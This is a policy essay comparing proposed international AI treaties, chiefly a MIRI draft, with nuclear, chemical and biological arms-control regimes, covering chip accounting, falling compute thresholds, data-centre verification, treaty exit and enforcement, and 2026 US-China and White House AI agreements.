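Advanced chips resemble fissile material in that very few suppliers can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, but a secret one would be hard to set up.

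Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor, and the count should match the records exactly.

Controlling AI chips is difficult because companies sell them by the million for ordinary business. If smugglers diverted 1% of a million H100s, the 10,000 missing chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, based on MIRI's assumptions about speed. To do so, they would have to be in one place or have very good connections, which would make them easier to find. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

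A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it makes the dangerous product without becoming part of it. The same chips can be used to train a banned model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors who count chips can learn where they are but not how they have been used, and chemical inspectors face the same problem.

Trained models are closer to pathogens than to nuclear material, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. An inventory would show nothing missing, and the copy can cross a border over the internet.

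| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained models | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | States with special plants | A few companies | Anyone with enough chips and skill | Many laboratories, and nature |
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, exactly | Yes, by growing it |
| Would good accounts show a theft? | Yes, within measurement error | Yes | No | No |

South Africa could show inspectors that it had dismantled its bombs because the uranium was still there to measure, but no government could prove in the same way that it had deleted every copy of a model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft doesn't try to recall these models, and only limits how much further they may be trained. A treaty that relies on controlling chips therefore has to take effect before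 a dangerous model exists.

### A limit that has to shrink

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can keep its significant quantity at 8 kg for decades. A limit on computation goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a treaty would have to cut its limit 27-fold over three years to hold capability constant.

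The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. The draft allows 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, partly because that many would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how that time changes.

| Years after the treaty starts | Training limit that holds capability constant | Time 16 H100s need to reach it | Number of H100s that would need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
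| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |

By the third year, even a single chip, costing about $30,000, would be too many. The threefold rate is an average of past trends and may not last. If the requirement only halved each year, the limit would still have to fall eightfold in three years.

For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. None of the three weapons treaties bans research as such, and their parties were not giving up a major commercial industry. The ban would be the hardest part of the draft to get states to accept, but the compute limit would soon become ineffective without it. A single discovery could also undermine the limit. By one estimate, the transformer, the design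 behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher and colleagues argue that governments could verify a research ban because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview. They also note that few experts can advance the frontier, and that these experts need computing power to test their ideas. But they expect AI systems to take over much of this research, and interviews would then reveal less.

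### Quantity or purpose?

The CWC's general-purpose criterion would work less well for AI than for chemicals, though it has the advantage of not going out of date. It works for chemicals because a hundred tonnes of sarin has no peaceful use. The most capable AI models are also the most useful commercially, so nearly every developer could give a good peaceful reason for building one.

The MIRI draft combines the two kinds of rule. It bans superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. The treaty's technical staff could approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

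Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation its training takes, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Baker and colleagues consider requiring developers to test whether a trained model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Governments might accept this rule more readily because it would let AI development continue. But it would protect people only if the tests were good, and it would do little if someone stole the model before testing finished.

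### Equal duties, unequal power

Unlike the NPT, the MIRI draft would set the same limits for every party, but it would give the United States and China more power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could amend the treaty without the other parties' votes. States outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses reactors to most states without comprehensive safeguards.

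The nuclear record gives some support to a treaty led by the strongest powers, since American and Soviet cooperation did much to make the NPT work. It also suggests that other countries would resent such a treaty. Companies that already had powerful private models could presumably keep using them, so the treaty would preserve their lead much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff preserved the lead of the five nuclear-weapon states.

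### Checking a data centre

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it says they are, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. The IAEA has the same two tasks. They describe six "layers" of checks:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
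- sensors, such as power meters, which could show whether the declared work accounts for everything a data centre did;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The sensors would track computation much as material accountancy tracks nuclear material. Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat, so governments would at first depend mainly on people. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out the small clusters that become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

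Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors in the data centres. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval for each training run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

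The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the CWC but makes them easier to block. Stopping an inspection under the CWC takes a three-quarters vote, whereas under the draft the whole Council has to approve one, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Inspectors would get in within 24 hours of approval, much faster than under the CWC.

The two countries most able to cheat could each refuse a surprise visit, which seems a serious weakness. The draft tries to compensate by letting both run their own intelligence efforts and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A defector revealed the Soviet biological programme, so asylum may be worth more than the inspections. The CWC's voting rule would still be better than letting either country refuse a visit.

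### Updating the rules and leaving the treaty

The CWC's parties took 600 days from the first formal proposal to put the Novichok agents on Schedule 1. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, an AI limit would be about six times too loose after that delay. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff could change a limit immediately in an emergency, which is much faster than under any of the three weapons treaties. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and one veto would restore the old limit.

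Leaving an AI treaty would be even more dangerous than leaving the NPT. A state with 10,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 77 times the draft's limit. A three-month notice period like the NPT's would therefore give other governments very little time to respond.

Scher and colleagues try to limit this head start. The Council could cap the yearly production of AI chips. It would also have to approve any sale of chip-making machines, even between parties to the treaty, in case a country joined, built a chip industry and then left. Destroying existing chips might have forced a departing state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they decided against it because people would lose the use of current AI systems.

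Exit from treaties is getting more attention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit* (2026) cites several arms control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 after six months' notice. North Korea's exit from the NPT suggests a stricter clause for AI, under which a departing state's chips would stay under inspection, or switched off, until other governments were satisfied.

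### Who would enforce it?

The Council could demand extra monitoring, make a violator hand over its chips or call for sanctions. The MIRI draft also lets any party, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities in a state that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say that writing these terms into the treaty would strengthen deterrence and let the treaty restrict when force is allowed.

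The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for bombing data centres, but after those strikes inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. They could likewise lose track of an AI model if someone had copied it before the data centre was bombed. The draft's legal argument is also weak, because it relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which refers to an armed attack. Nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States or China, so the threat would work mostly against weaker countries.

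### An "IAEA for AI"?

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of the idea the next month. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT entered into force. An AI agency could likewise start with voluntary tasks, such as testing inspection equipment, and take on compulsory inspections if governments later agreed to them. Neutral inspectors could also clear a state of a false accusation, which a rival's intelligence agency could not do convincingly.

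One objection is that the agency would not yet have the tools it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the proposals depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that does "not yet exist at governance grade". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the IAEA and the OPCW as useful models, but warns that enforcement is difficult when the major powers are at odds, that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and that companies might gain too much influence over the agency. An AI agency that had to spread the benefits of AI as well as police it would face the same conflict of roles as the IAEA.

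The lack of tools is a strong reason not to promise reliable inspections soon, but it is also a reason to set up a small agency early to build and test the tools. The BWC shows the risk of signing first and leaving verification for later, because it still has no inspectors after half a century.

The IAEA is also only a partial model for an AI agency, which would need methods more like the OPCW's to judge what chips were being used for.

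### What governments agreed in 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. These measures don't place any limits on AI yet, but they could be an early step towards a treaty, since Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT.

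Four days later Trump and executives of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties or supervising government agency, and does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test. The accord is somewhat stronger than the BWC's yearly declarations, which nobody audits, but it binds no government and no Chinese company has signed it.

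The White House has since added deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, it said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A federal task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. It has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

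Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency reported Xi's words more generally, as a call to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Like the Geneva Protocol, such an agreement covers only use, and it would be very hard to verify because an inspector can't see from outside whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

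Neither Trump nor Xi seems close to accepting limits like those in the MIRI draft. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he has also urged countries to use open-source AI, which governments could not recall under a treaty.

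The two governments are also competing over chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the United States extended its licensing requirements to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. It also reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened countermeasures.

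These controls may slow China's AI companies, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips, as controls on precursors once pushed Iraq to make its own chemicals. If China succeeds, an AI treaty would lose one of its main advantages, a supply chain with only a few companies to watch. Baker and colleagues suggest an alternative that might suit both sides. If American officials could verify how buyers used exported chips, they could allow sales for peaceful uses, and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to accept the monitoring that a treaty would later need.
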